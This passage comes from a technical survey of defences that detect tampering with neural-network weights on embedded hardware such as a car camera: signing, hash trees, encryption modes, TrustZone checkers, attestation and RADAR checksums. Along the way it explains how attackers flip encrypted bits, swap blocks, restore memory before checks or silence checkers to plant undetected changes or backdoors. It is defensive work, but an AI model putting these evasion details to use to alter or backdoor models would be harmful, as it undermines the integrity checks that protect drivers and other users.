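| A and B together | 31 and 9 | 56 | 56 |
| C and D together | 1 and 48 | 39 | 87 |
| Root | 56 and 39 | 41 | 77 |

When the checker reaches block C, it hashes the two weights and gets 17. It combines 17 with the recorded 48 for block D to get 87, then combines the recorded 56 for blocks A and B with 87 to get 77. The check fails because 77 doesn't match the signed root, 41. The checker finds the fault without reading any weights in A, B or D.

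An attacker could make an intact block C fail its check by altering the recorded value for block D. To rule this out, the checker can first recompute the root from the recorded values alone, which means reading far less data than checking the weights would. With a real hash function, an attacker can't choose recorded values that make a bad block pass.

The tree doesn't show in advance which block to check, so if the change could be in any block, the checker may still have to go through all of them to find it.

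A 3.4 MB model divides into 831 blocks of 4,096 bytes, and the path from a block to the root has ten steps. Checking one block means hashing the block and then ten pairs of digests. The block digests take up about 27 KB and can stay in ordinary memory. Only the 32-byte root needs protected storage, which suits a security processor with little memory of its own.

The blocks can differ in size. In *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity*, Ali and Cassioli (2026) use one block per tensor (a named array of numbers, such as the biases of one layer). Each digest covers the tensor's name, number type and shape as well as its contents, so an attacker can't swap two tensors of the same size unnoticed. They tested three synthetic models with 5 to 80 tensors, changing one byte at a time, and their program identified the changed tensor in every trial. As they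 point out, this result follows from the design, so the tests mainly show that the program works.

This method suits a weight alarm because it gives the small high-precision arrays their own digests. A very large tensor can have its own smaller tree. To locate a change, the checker needs the root and either the original tree or an authentic copy of the file to rebuild it from.

### Signing standards and tools

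The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published its Model Signing specification, OMS, in June 2025. OMS stores the manifest and its signature together in a separate file. Maruseac and colleagues explain that the signer can use ordinary certificates, a key pair without a certificate, or Sigstore, which signs with short-lived certificates and records each signing in a public log. The log helps a manufacturer discover signatures that someone else made in its name. A fixed public key in the security processor is the simplest choice for checking a file in a car that often has no connection.

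NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Its instructions use DashCamNet, a network for dashboard cameras, as the example. OpenSSF describes a prototype for Google's model-sharing site Kaggle that signs models automatically when their makers upload them. IBM signs its Granite language models but still calls the feature experimental.

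Signature checking has lagged behind signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that signature checks still have to be enforced manually when models are downloaded, although an add-on for Kubernetes, which manages programs on groups of servers, can check a signature before a model starts. The reference tools for OMS are a Python library and a command-line program, so a camera maker has to build the same checks into its own start-up code.

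The camera should require the manufacturer's signature, even if the site that distributes the file has signed it too. Many software registries sign whatever their users upload. A release uploaded with a stolen access token gets the same registry signature as a genuine one (Nesbitt, 2026, *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*).

The signature has to come from outside the model because the common file formats have no built-in integrity check. A safetensors file begins with a header that lists each array's name, number type, shape and position, but no digest. ONNX files can carry descriptive metadata, but as Flores and colleagues note, nothing enforces it when the model runs. GGUF also has general-purpose metadata fields. A small project, writerslogic's *c2pa-ml*, uses these spaces in all three formats to store a signed manifest inside the model file. The usual software can still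 load the model, but nothing requires it to check the manifest.

CoSAI prefers a separate signature file because it works with any format. But someone can delete the file, so the camera has to treat a missing signature as a failed check.

### Why encrypted weights can still change

Manufacturers often encrypt weights to stop competitors from copying them, but an attacker can alter encrypted weights without being able to read them.

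In counter mode (CTR), a common way of using the AES cipher, the device generates a stream of secret bits from its key. It combines the stream with the weights by XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. Flipping one bit of an encrypted weight therefore flips only the same bit of the decrypted weight. For example, if the weight is 5, or 00000101, and the secret bits are 10110010, the encrypted weight is 10110111. If an attacker flips the first bit, the device decrypts the resulting 00110111 to 10000101, which is −123. The attacker doesn't need the key, and decryption doesn't signal an error.

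Cipher block chaining (CBC) works on blocks of 16 bytes, or sixteen 8-bit weights. To recover block i, the device decrypts the stored block Cᵢ and combines it by XOR with the stored block before it:

Pᵢ = D(Cᵢ) ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁

Flipping one bit of Cᵢ turns all sixteen weights in block i into unpredictable values. But Cᵢ is also used unchanged in the formula for the next block, so the same flip changes exactly one chosen bit there. An attacker can therefore make a precise change to one weight while corrupting the sixteen in the block before it.

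Cantoro, Deligiannis and colleagues at the Politecnico di Torino and partner institutions tested whether this spreading of errors could help detect accidental faults (*Evaluating Data Encryption Effects on the Resilience of an Artificial Neural Network*, 2020). Their network had 283 weights and sorted points on a plane into three classes. They encrypted the weights in five AES modes, flipped random stored bits, decrypted the weights and ran the network.

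A fault might turn a weight into "not a number", a special floating-point code for an invalid result, which the program could detect. It might also damage the padding. AES needs whole blocks, and the 283 weights, at eight bytes each, leave the last block eight bytes short. The software fills the gap with eight bytes that each contain the number 8, and after decryption the device can check that they are intact.

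The table gives the results for single bit flips with the padding check switched on. The unencrypted weights had no padding.

| Encryption | Effect of one flipped stored bit after decryption | Changed the network's answers undetected | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One bit | 24% | 0.3% |
| CTR | One bit | 22.8% | 0.6% |
| OFB | One bit | 22% | 1.4% |
| CBC | One block and one bit of the next | 98.2% | 1.2% |
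| CFB | One bit and the whole next block | 96.4% | 1.8% |
| PCBC | Everything from that block to the end | 0.6% | 99.4% |

CTR and OFB made almost no difference. CBC and CFB made accidental faults much worse, because a bit flip that would usually have been harmless corrupted at least a whole block. Encrypting weights with CBC or CFB without an integrity check therefore makes the network less reliable. Only PCBC, which carries an error all the way to the padding, allowed the device to detect nearly every fault.

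Deligiannis, Cantoro and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Integration of Reliability and Security Mechanisms*, repeated the work with a second network, which reads handwritten digits and has about 3.3 million weights. Each experiment injected 3,454 faults into the small network or 4,145 into the large one. PCBC with the padding check detected 99.9 per cent of single-bit flips in the large network and close to 100 per cent of faults in which 10 to 500 bits flipped at once. Without the padding check, it still detected 75.5 per cent of single-bit flips in the large network, because the damage spread to so many weights that a calculation usually produced an invalid number.

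The few misses probably come from the padding rule. A garbled last byte has a 1 in 256 chance of being 1, which looks like valid padding one byte long. That would let about 0.4 per cent of faults through. In the large network, three quarters of those would be caught because they produce invalid numbers, leaving 0.1 per cent, which matches the measured rate.

These are good results for radiation and ageing, but an attacker can avoid the check. PCBC decrypts each block with the formula

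Pᵢ = D(Cᵢ) ⊕ Pᵢ₋₁ ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁

Earlier blocks affect a later one in the same way whatever their order. If an attacker swaps two stored blocks, the weights from the first to the second become garbage, but everything after them decrypts correctly, including the padding. Deligiannis and colleagues studied only natural faults. They acknowledge that encryption alone can't detect every corruption, and point to authenticated encryption for deliberate ones.

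Authenticated encryption adds a message authentication code to the encrypted weights. AES-GCM, a widely used version, combines counter mode with such a code, and the device rejects the weights if the code is wrong. Because the code depends on a shared key, it doesn't replace the manufacturer's signature.

### Binding weights to one device

The second check in the definition of an authorised change is that the weights are meant for this device. This needs only a camera type or serial number in the signed manifest, so that a genuine camera rejects a file meant for another camera. A counterfeit camera can skip the check, so some manufacturers want weights that work properly only on the original hardware.

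Small manufacturing variations make every chip different, and a physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that uses them as a fingerprint. The device sends the circuit a number, called a challenge, and the circuit returns a response that depends on the chip. In *A PUF-Based Approach for Copy Protection of Intellectual Property*, Dorfmeister, Ferrarotti and colleagues (2026) use these responses to encrypt some of a network's weights. For each chosen weight, their program picks a random challenge, combines the response with the weight by XOR and stores the challenge beside the model. The original chip can recover the weight because it gives the same response again, whereas another chip gives a different response and so produces a wrong value.

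The researchers tested this on four small networks that recognised digits, clothing, spoken commands and the sentiment of film reviews. Encrypting 5 per cent of one layer's weights lowered accuracy significantly, and encrypting about 20 per cent was enough for copy protection. On the right device, the digit network regained its full accuracy. But they simulated the fingerprint in software, and assumed an attacker who has the model file but can't query the device or read its memory while it runs. A real device's responses also vary slightly with temperature and age. Unless the device corrects these errors, each wrong response bit flips a bit in a weight.

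The method protects against copying but does not detect changes. It uses XOR, so flipping a bit in an encrypted weight flips a bit in the decrypted one, as in counter mode. After loading, the decrypted weights are in ordinary memory, where malware can read or alter them.

The protection is also designed to make a copied model inaccurate rather than unusable, because that is harder to notice. This could be dangerous in a car. If a garage replaced the camera's circuit board without encrypting the weights again, the camera would appear to work but miss pedestrians. The security processor can prevent this by computing the digests after decryption and starting the model only if they match the signed ones.

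The Weight Custody Manifest, an open draft standard from the security company OPAQUE, binds weights to approved hardware and software in data centres. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the weights stay encrypted until the receiving machine supplies signed evidence of its hardware and the program it is running. A separate service checks the evidence and releases the key. The public demonstration uses made-up evidence, and the check can't distinguish a legitimate hardware key from one that an attacker has extracted.

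The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* adds that the machine must renew its permission regularly, or stop and erase the key. In a car, that rule could switch off the camera during a long drive without a signal, so the permission would need to last much longer.

### Models that keep learning on the device

Some devices continue training after they leave the factory. A camera might adapt to its own lens or to local road signs. Every training step legitimately changes the weights, so the factory's reference values no longer match and someone has to approve new ones.

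Each camera could upload its new weights for the manufacturer to test and sign. This would keep the signing key at the factory, but a million cameras would produce a million different models to test. At the other extreme, the learning program could approve its own updates, but any malware that took control of it could then approve any change.

A workable compromise is to let the security processor approve updates within limits signed by the manufacturer. The limits could set which arrays may change, how far each weight may move from its factory value, and how well the model must still perform on a fixed set of test images. If an 8-bit weight may move at most four steps, the processor will reject a change from 5 to −123. After approving an update, the processor would record the new root using a key valid only for this camera's learned weights, so a thief couldn't use the key to forge updates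 for other cars.

Keeping the learned part small reduces how much must be measured and signed again after an update. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that fine-tuning, or further training for a particular use, often changes only some of the parameters, and calls for measuring and signing just those again. In the 831-block example, changing one block means computing a new digest for that block and ten more on the way to the root. If training adjusts every weight, even slightly, the tree saves no work. The factory can also fix the main weights permanently, so that they keep their original signature, and add a small separate array that learns.

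Learned updates also need version numbers, but they would soon use up a row of 64 fuses. The security processor can instead count the updates in rewritable protected memory and tie each one to the factory version it started from.

A hash chain can protect the record of what the device learned. In a test published in 2026, *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* computed each new hash from the new weights, the previous hash and a hash of the training data for that step.

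hₜ = H(weightsₜ, hₜ₋₁, H(dataₜ))

*Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (2026) reports that adding 0.01 to the weights at step 3 of a ten-step hash chain changed all eight hashes from that step onwards. The check works only if the genuine final hash is stored somewhere the attacker can't reach, such as the security processor. Otherwise, the attacker can recompute the chain and replace the final hash too.

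A compromised training process is a harder problem. Suppose someone puts altered signs along a road and the camera learns the wrong thing from them. The learning program still runs correctly, the security processor records the update, and every digest matches. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* warns that checks on the model alone may miss this kind of data poisoning.

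Repeating the training can reveal some attacks. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) treats a training step as a function that takes the old weights and a batch of data and returns the new weights. A checker that has both inputs can run the step again and compare the results. This would expose malware that had substituted other weights, but poisoned data would produce the same poisoned weights both times. The repeat also has to use identical arithmetic, since Liu and Tsai found that changing one compiler setting changed the bytes of a converted model.

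Test images will reveal a badly damaged model, but probably not a backdoor as subtle as OneFlip's. The backup should therefore keep its factory weights and never receive the learned ones, so that a poisoned update can reach only one copy. A camera that can apply the brakes is safer still if it doesn't learn in the car at all. It can instead send images to the manufacturer, which can inspect them, train a new model and sign it as an ordinary update.

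## Placing the checker where an attacker cannot reach it

Malware that can overwrite the camera's weights may also be able to overwrite the program that checks them. It could then make every check report a match, even after altering the model. The checker should therefore run where the attacker can't write, but it must still be able to read the weights the accelerator is using. Moving the checker further from the model usually makes it harder to attack but also limits what it can read.

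### In ordinary software or the hypervisor

The cheapest place for a checker is inside the program that runs the model, because it needs no extra hardware there. It can read whatever the program can, sometimes including the accelerator's copy of the weights. But malware that takes over the program also controls the checker, and a single bit flip in the checking code might disable it.

Yanzuo Chen and colleagues studied models compiled into stand-alone programs. Attackers can evade earlier defences for weights when those defences are part of the same program, according to the abstract in Security Boulevard's *NDSS 2025* (2026). Their alternative, BitShield, builds checksums into the model's own calculations, so an attacker can't simply skip them. Conference Intel's *BitShield*, a review of their talk, reports that the system stopped all the attacks on the program's code and cut the success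 rate of attacks on the weights by 93 per cent, with an overhead of 2.47 per cent. A check inside the program is therefore worth having against bit flips, but malware that controls the program can replace all of it, including the check.

A checker in another virtual machine can survive such a takeover. The hypervisor has to give the checker read-only access to the areas that hold the weights. To silence the checker, an attacker must break into its virtual machine or into the hypervisor. This setup requires a second operating system, which takes up memory and processor time.

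The hypervisor can read every virtual machine's memory and stop a machine from writing to its own weights once they have loaded. But it also carries the alarm, so an attacker who controls the hypervisor can silence both the checker and the alarm.

Neither option suits the smallest devices. Microcontrollers lack the memory management unit that a hypervisor relies on, as Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues point out in *VECODI* (2026).

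### In a trusted execution environment

Arm TrustZone, the most common trusted execution environment on embedded chips, divides a processor into a secure world and a normal world. The operating system and the model run in the normal world and can't access secure memory. Software in the secure world can read the memory of both worlds, so a checker there can read the weights while keeping its keys and reference values in secure memory.

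Malware in the operating system can't alter this checker but may be able to stop it from running. If ordinary software has to call the secure world to start each check, the malware can block those calls. The secure world therefore needs its own timer to start the checks.

Microchip's *Prevention of Non-Secure Region against Software Attacks* describes a timed check of this kind for ordinary firmware. At start-up, the secure software computes a digest of the firmware and stores it in secure memory. It recomputes the digest at set intervals and restores the original copy if the two differ. On a small chip, the firmware often includes the weights, so the same check can cover them. If the firmware was altered before start-up, the stored digest will match the altered version, so the device must check the manufacturer's signature before computing the digest.

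Secure memory is often too small to hold a model. The microcontroller board that Kiri and colleagues used has 64 KB of secure working memory and 192 KB for the normal world, and their image classifier took up about 76 KB. The checker can still run in secure memory, because a hash function reads data in small pieces and keeps only a short running result.

Keeping the model out of the secure world also leaves less code to trust. On the same board, running the whole model in the secure world would have meant trusting 34,865 lines of code, while the researchers' isolation and checking functions needed only 1,523.

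### In a separate chip or beside the accelerator

A separate security chip has its own processor and memory, so malware on the main processor can't alter its program. A common type is the trusted platform module (TPM), which stores keys and signs data with them. But a TPM usually can't read main memory, so it relies on other software to send it the weights or their digest. Malware in that software can send the correct digest while the model runs on altered weights.

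Sending the weights of a 3.4 MB model to a separate chip over a 10-megabit-per-second link would take about 2.7 seconds, so a separate chip is better at protecting keys than at measuring memory. An on-chip security processor with direct access to main memory can do both.

A checking circuit beside the accelerator can read the weights as they arrive for the calculation, which none of the other checkers can reliably do. It uses no time on the main processor, and ordinary malware can't rewrite it. But only the chip's designer can add one, and an attacker may still be able to change its settings or reference values through the software that configures the accelerator.

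| Place | What an attacker must control to silence the checker | Weights it can read | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own program | The program, or sometimes one bit of its code | The program's copy, sometimes the accelerator's | Some processor time |
| Another virtual machine | That machine or the hypervisor | Areas that the hypervisor shares | A second operating system, with memory and processor time |
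| Hypervisor | The hypervisor | All virtual machines' memory, and the accelerator's if the chip allows it | Processor time and a chip that supports virtual machines |
| TrustZone | The secure software, or the chip through a physical fault | Main memory, and the accelerator's if the chip allows it | Processor time and a little secure memory |
| Separate security chip | The chip, or the software that supplies its data | Only what other components send | An extra component and a slow link |
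| Logic beside the accelerator | Its configuration, or the chip's design | The weights that reach the accelerator | Extra circuits on the chip |

For the driver-assistance camera, the checker should probably run in TrustZone or on an on-chip security processor, with its own timer. The hypervisor can make the weights read-only after loading. If the secure software can't read the accelerator's memory, a second checker in the program that runs the model can check the copy of the weights there, though with weaker protection.

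### HistoTrust

HistoTrust, a system from the French research institute CEA-Leti, combines TrustZone with a separate security chip. Paulin, Hennebert and colleagues (2021) designed it to keep trustworthy records of the data that industrial devices produce. Paulin, Joud and colleagues (2023) extended it to record the outputs of neural networks.

Pereira, Paulin and Hennebert (2026), in *Beyond Histotrust*, added a check for altered weights. They considered an attacker who flips bits in a factory robot's neural network by repeatedly sending very small messages, which a network intrusion detector can miss. OwnYourAI's *Beyond Histotrust*, a commercial summary of the paper, gives the sequence:

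1. Each time the robot runs its model, it computes a digest of the memory area that holds the model.
2. Software in TrustZone compares this digest with a protected reference value.
3. If they differ, the robot creates a signed alert.
4. The robot sends the alert to a blockchain, a shared record that no single participant can rewrite, which passes it to the other robots.

In the 2021 design, a security chip (a TPM called the ST33) stores the secret keys, and TrustZone protects them while the device uses them. Malware in the robot's ordinary software therefore can't sign a false alert in the robot's name, but it might still block a real one by cutting the network connection.

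The comparison in step 2 is only as reliable as the digest from step 1. If ordinary software computes the digest and passes it to TrustZone, malware can substitute the digest of a clean copy. On a device that follows this design, the secure software should itself read and hash the memory holding the weights that the model runs from. OwnYourAI describes an attack that alters weights in flash, but a device that runs its model from a loaded copy has to hash that copy.

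OwnYourAI reports a detection time of 3.2 milliseconds after the first bit flip. This isn't quite the same as how much the check slows the model down. If the check accounts for most of that time, it would take up about a tenth of the time available for each frame in a camera that processes 30 frames a second. A larger model would take longer to hash.

Paulin and colleagues reported in 2021 that their security measures didn't affect performance in use, but that version recorded data and didn't hash a model at every run. The tests also weren't run in a working factory. CEA-Leti's *HistoTrust* (2026) describes a demonstrator that uses circuit boards in place of the robots and has the network analyse pre-recorded images.

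### The Pathtronic design

A patent application from the company Pathtronic puts the checker beside the circuits that run the model. In *Systems And Methods Of Security For Trusted Artificial Intelligence Hardware Processing* (Kumar Addepalli, Jyothi and Poojari, 2020), each compute block of the accelerator contains arithmetic units, security units and a small controller. Before the block runs a model, the controller takes these steps:

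1. It fetches the expected digest and, if the model is encrypted, the decryption key from a memory reserved for security data.
2. It sets up a security unit to compute hashes.
3. The security unit hashes the whole model, or one chunk of it, and compares the result with the expected digest.
4. If they match, the block decrypts the model and runs it. If they don't, it refuses to run the model.

The weights are hashed before they are decrypted, so the expected digest must be that of the encrypted weights. The user supplies this digest, so the device also needs a way to confirm that it came from an authorised person, such as by checking the manufacturer's signature.

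Several users can share the accelerator through what the application calls virtual lanes. A lane is a share of the accelerator's circuits and memory, not a virtual machine. Each model and each user has an identifier, and the hardware uses these to decide which part of the local memory a lane may access. Models stay encrypted in memory until they reach a compute block in their assigned lane, and the accelerator erases their credentials after they finish. If the user's identity changes during a run, the lane stops and alerts the software that manages the lanes.

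In the camera, the main model and the backup could each have its own lane, so that neither could overwrite the other's weights inside the accelerator. A fault in the shared controller could still affect both.

Kumar Addepalli and colleagues also consider a manufacturer that hides a malicious circuit in the chip. They propose a detector that compares each area's activity with the operations it should be performing and flags any area that is active when it should be idle. A hidden circuit could disable any checker built into hardware in a way that no software update can repair.

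The application describes a design without published measurements, so its effects on speed, power use and chip area are unknown. The design's main advantage is that it puts the security unit and the arithmetic units in the same block. To benefit fully, the block would have to keep each chunk of weights in its own memory after hashing it and calculate from that copy. If it fetched the chunk from main memory again, the weights could change between the two reads.

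### The gap between check and use

The checker can read a block of weights and find it correct, and a bit in the block can flip five milliseconds later. If the accelerator then uses the altered weight, the camera's output is wrong even though the check was accurate. Security engineers call this the time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

A checker can miss changes to the weights if it and the accelerator read different copies. *Remote Attestation* (2021), a literature review, notes that attackers often exploit the moment when a device copies code from slow storage to faster memory, because they can alter the new copy after the device has checked the old one. Weights are copied in the same way. Bits can also flip in a GPU's own memory, where a checker that reads only the main memory can't detect them. *SAVE* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) aims to tolerate such flips in applications such as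 self-driving cars.

A processor's cache, which stores copies of recently used data, can also hide a changed weight from a checker. If Rowhammer flips a bit in main memory while the cache still holds the original value, a checker that reads through the cache will get the correct weight, but an accelerator that reads main memory directly will get the wrong one. The checker can avoid this by clearing its cached copy before each read, which slows the check.

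Malware can also leave the correct weights where they are and run the model from an altered copy elsewhere. The checker will then keep confirming weights the model no longer uses. Deep TROJ, the page-table attack described earlier, has a similar effect, so the checker has to cover the code and address tables as well as the weights.

VECODI, a system by Kiri and colleagues for microcontrollers with one processor core, uses TrustZone to lock a model's weights after checking them. It first computes a digest of the model and the code that runs it. If the digest is correct, the secure software marks their memory as secure, so that ordinary software can't write to it. For each run, the secure software turns off interrupts, the signals that make a processor switch to another task, so that no other program can run while the memory is open. It then opens the memory, runs the model and closes the memory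 again.

This added 0.83 milliseconds to a run of about 1,161 milliseconds, or 0.07 per cent. Setting up the protected memory, which a device would normally do once per session, took another 76.57 milliseconds. In tests, the hardware blocked ordinary software from reading the protected weights or overwriting the protected code.

The delay to other tasks is a bigger problem. With interrupts off, the chip can't respond to anything else for more than a second, long enough for a car at 100 km/h to travel about 32 metres. The method also depends on the chip having a single core. In a camera with several cores, the others would keep running, so the hypervisor would have to block writes from all of them and from any device that can write to memory directly.

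VECODI's published pseudocode computes the digest before it locks the memory. Locking first is safer because nothing can then change the weights between the two steps.

Locking the weights doesn't prevent bit flips from Rowhammer or radiation, so the checker has to keep checking them. Kiri and colleagues leave fault injection out of their threat model.

The camera could hold back each result until a second check confirms that the weights are unchanged. This would catch most induced bit flips, because an attacker can rarely flip a weak memory cell back on demand. But malware that can write to the weights could restore them before the second check. Waiting also delays every result, including a warning to brake.

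Circuits beside the accelerator could hash each weight on its way into the calculation and release the result only if the final digest matched the expected value. This closes most of the gap between checking the weights and using them, without a second read of memory. But it would miss later changes on a chip that loads its weights once and keeps them.

### Remote attestation

Remote attestation lets another computer confirm what a device has in its memory. It could allow the manufacturer's server to check the camera, or the virtual machine that runs the backup to check the main model. The verifier is the computer that asks for the evidence. The exchange has four steps:

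1. The verifier sends a random number, called a challenge or nonce.
2. Protected code on the device computes a message authentication code from the challenge and the memory contents, using a secret key.
3. The device returns the result.
4. The verifier computes the code that the correct memory would produce and compares the two.

De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, write the calculation as

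H = MAC_K(challenge ‖ memory)

where K is the key and ‖ means that one piece of data follows the other. Some devices sign the result with a private key instead. Without the challenge, malware could record a correct answer before altering the weights and send it again later. The random number makes each answer valid only once.

But a fresh answer shows only what the memory contained during the check, not before it or between checks, as *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024) stresses. Malware can therefore pass by restoring the original contents before each reading, and it can use the incoming request as its cue.

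RATA, a small circuit designed by De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, records when the memory last changed. One version stores the time, but small devices rarely have a trustworthy clock, so another stores the number of a challenge sent by the verifier. Suppose malware alters the memory after challenge 17 and restores it before challenge 18. The circuit detects the writes and stores the number 18 when that challenge arrives, so the verifier can see that the memory has changed since challenge 17. If it authorised no update in that time, it can tell that the change was unauthorised, even though the contents are correct again.

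The researchers built RATA for the MSP430, a very small microcontroller. The version without a clock added 3.8 per cent more logic and 4.8 per cent more registers to the processor. RATA can make attestation faster because, when nothing has changed, the device needs to process only the 32-byte record. This took about a tenth of the time needed to process 4 KB of memory.

RATA monitors program memory, so it could cover weights stored there with the code but not weights in working memory. It detects changes from write signals, which a radiation-induced bit flip doesn't produce. A device that sends only the short record will miss such a flip, so it should still hash all the weights regularly.

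Ordinary attestation doesn't show which weights produced a particular result. VECODI adds a proof of execution, a signed statement that ties the result to the model and the code that ran. Computing the signature took about 230 milliseconds on the test board, which is too long to sign every camera frame on a chip of that class.

In the car, remote attestation is more useful for verifying the checker than for raising the alarm, because the alarm must work without a connection. The manufacturer's server could confirm at intervals that the security processor is running genuine software. The server should treat a missing reply as suspicious, since malware may be blocking it, though a car in an underground garage will also fail to reply.

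### What chips offered in 2025 and 2026

Confidential computing isolates a running program from the machine's operating system and produces signed evidence of what is running, called attestation. The best-known hardware for it is made for servers and powerful computers. Kiri and colleagues cite systems that run whole models with attestation on Intel's SGX processors and NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU, but consider such hardware unsuitable for low-cost devices.

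Embedded chips have several parts that a weight alarm needs. The STM32N6, a microcontroller with a built-in accelerator, can store its weights in encrypted form and decrypt them as they enter the calculation. STMicroelectronics' *ST Neural-ART NPU* reports that this adds only three or four clock cycles of latency. A trusted application sets the keys, and the decrypted weights normally stay inside the accelerator. But if the main processor has to compute part of the network, the accelerator decrypts the weights for that part into temporary memory that the processor can read.

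STMicroelectronics presents this as protection against copying and describes no integrity check, so the accelerator would decrypt altered weights and use them. The encryption depends on each weight's address, so swapping two encrypted blocks makes them decrypt to garbage. But an attacker could copy an old encrypted block back to its original address, and it would decrypt correctly if the key hadn't changed. The example software comes with fixed keys, which a manufacturer has to replace.

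Other products protect the software around the model or keep its weights secret:

- Arm's Runtime Security Engine is an on-chip security processor that stores measurements of the firmware made during start-up. The messaging software in Trusted Firmware-A's *Runtime Security Engine (RSE)* supports only the start-up phase, when a single core is running, so a device maker would have to extend it to report changes to the weights later.
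- OP-TEE is an open-source operating system for TrustZone. Its attestation service measures the trusted applications that run in the secure world, according to FOSDEM's *Remote Attestation on Arm TrustZone OP-TEE with VERAISON Verifier*. It would need an addition to measure weights in the normal world.
- Some STM32 chips can produce signed attestation evidence with a private key that the device stores in encrypted form, as STMicroelectronics' *Initial Attestation using Mbed TLS and the STM32 coupling and chaining bridge* explains. This could carry a digest of the weights, but other software has to compute it.
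- Thistle's *Linux memory protection* describes a product that decrypts a model in TrustZone and gives only approved programs access to the result. An addition to the Linux kernel enforces the rule, so malware that controls the kernel could get round it.
- The machine-learning security package from the chipmaker NXP deals with misleading inputs, copying through repeated queries and the extraction of private training data. For other threats, NXP's *Security for Machine Learning Package* (2025) refers users to the chip's general security features.

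A camera maker could therefore buy secure key storage, isolated memory and signed evidence, but would probably have to write the software that repeatedly compares the loaded weights with their reference values.

The isolation can also fail. In TrustZone on microcontrollers, all the secure software shares one protected area, so a flaw in one part can expose the keys or the update system. Physical attacks are another risk. In a 2023 study cited by Kiri and colleagues, Saß, Mitev and Sadeghi used several glitches to defeat the glitch protection on chips with TrustZone. GPUBreach, described earlier, used memory faults to cross the boundary between programs on a GPU.

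## Checking the weights while the model runs

Once the checker has a protected place to run, its effectiveness depends on how it turns a block of weights into a short value for comparison, and how often it does so. A faster calculation allows more frequent checks but is usually easier for an attacker to evade.

### Choosing a checksum

Which kind of checksum the camera needs depends on what an attacker can read and what they can overwrite.

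A plain checksum uses a simple public formula, such as the sum of all the weights in a block or a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), which treats the data as one long number and keeps the remainder from a special kind of division. Both are fast and catch most accidental errors, but an attacker who can read the weights can work out a second change that cancels the first one's effect on the checksum. *Bit-Flipping Attack Exploration and Countermeasure in 5G Network* (2025) describes an attacker who can't read an encrypted message but still gets past the check about half the time by flipping one bit of the message and one matching bit of its checksum.

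A keyed checksum combines a secret with a formula that takes little compute, for example by adding some weights and subtracting others in a hidden pattern. The attacker can read the weights but can't tell which changes would cancel out. To save space, designers often make these checksums only a few bits long, so an attacker who rewrites many weights at once may go undetected by chance, with a probability of one in four for a two-bit checksum.

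A cryptographic digest such as SHA-256 needs no secret, because even an attacker who knows the weights and the reference value can't find altered weights that give the same digest.

As explained earlier, a digest fails if the attacker can overwrite the reference value, but a message authentication code with a secret key doesn't. The device can therefore keep the codes in ordinary memory beside the weights. To stop an attacker from swapping two blocks or putting back an old block with its old code, the code for block i should cover more than the weights:

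codeᵢ = MAC_K(version ‖ i ‖ blockᵢ)

The checker has to take the version number from its own protected memory.

| Does the check still work if the attacker can … | read the weights? | read the reference value? | overwrite the reference value? | read the key? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain checksum | No | No | No | Has no key |
| Short keyed checksum | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cryptographic digest | Yes | Yes | No | Has no key |
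| Message authentication code | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Codes for small blocks take up a lot of memory. *Tessera* (2026) describes a design for sending encrypted weights to an accelerator. It calls the design's lack of an integrity check a critical gap and suggests adding a code to each cache line, the small unit in which a processor fetches memory. With a common line size of 64 bytes and a 16-byte code, this would add a quarter to the size of the model.

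For the camera, SHA-256 and the hash tree described earlier are probably the best choice, because only the root needs protection and there is no secret key to steal.

The main objection is speed. *SilentStriker* (2025), which presents an attack on language models, calls scanning billions of parameters "prohibitively expensive". At one gigabyte per second, hashing a model with eight billion 8-bit weights takes eight seconds, which is too long to do before every answer. A small security processor that hashes 100 MB per second would need 34 milliseconds for the camera's 3.4 MB, slightly more than the time between frames. Hashing a few blocks at a time may still be practical, but designers who want to check every weight each time the model runs have looked for faster methods.

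### RADAR

In *RADAR*, Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021) designed a keyed checksum around the typical behaviour of one attack, the 2019 bit-flip attack, which searches for the most damaging bits. They ran the attack 100 times on each of two 8-bit image networks, with ten flips per run. All 1,000 flips in ResNet-20 and 913 of the 1,000 in ResNet-18 hit the top bit of a weight. Most of the chosen weights were small, and the flip made them very large.

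RADAR therefore concentrates on the top bit. For each layer of the network, it works as follows:

1. Interleave the weights, so that neighbours fall into different groups. In a layer of 128 weights, for example, one group could take weights 0, 8, 16 and so on up to 120.
2. Divide the reordered weights into groups of G.
3. Mask each group with a secret 16-bit key, used repeatedly along the group. A key bit of 0 negates the weight, and a 1 leaves it alone.
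4. Add up the masked weights to get M.
5. Reduce M to a two-bit signature.
6. When the weights arrive from main memory for a calculation, compute the signature again and compare it with the original in protected on-chip memory.
7. If they differ, set every weight in the group to zero.

The two bits of the signature are

S_A = ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2

S_B = ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2

where the brackets mean rounding down and "mod 2" gives 0 for an even number and 1 for an odd one. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight changes M by exactly 128, which always changes S_B. Two such flips in the same direction change M by 256, which leaves S_B as it was but changes S_A. Two flips in opposite directions cancel out, and the mask is there to deal with them.

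In a group with the weights 5, −3, 12 and 7, flipping the top bit changes 5 to −123 and −3 to 125.

| State of the group | Sum M | S_A, S_B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask, original weights | 5 − 3 + 12 + 7 = 21 | 0, 0 | Reference |
| No mask, first weight flipped | −123 − 3 + 12 + 7 = −107 | 1, 1 | Detected |
| No mask, first two weights flipped | −123 + 125 + 12 + 7 = 21 | 0, 0 | Missed |
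| Second weight negated, original weights | 5 + 3 + 12 + 7 = 27 | 0, 0 | Reference |
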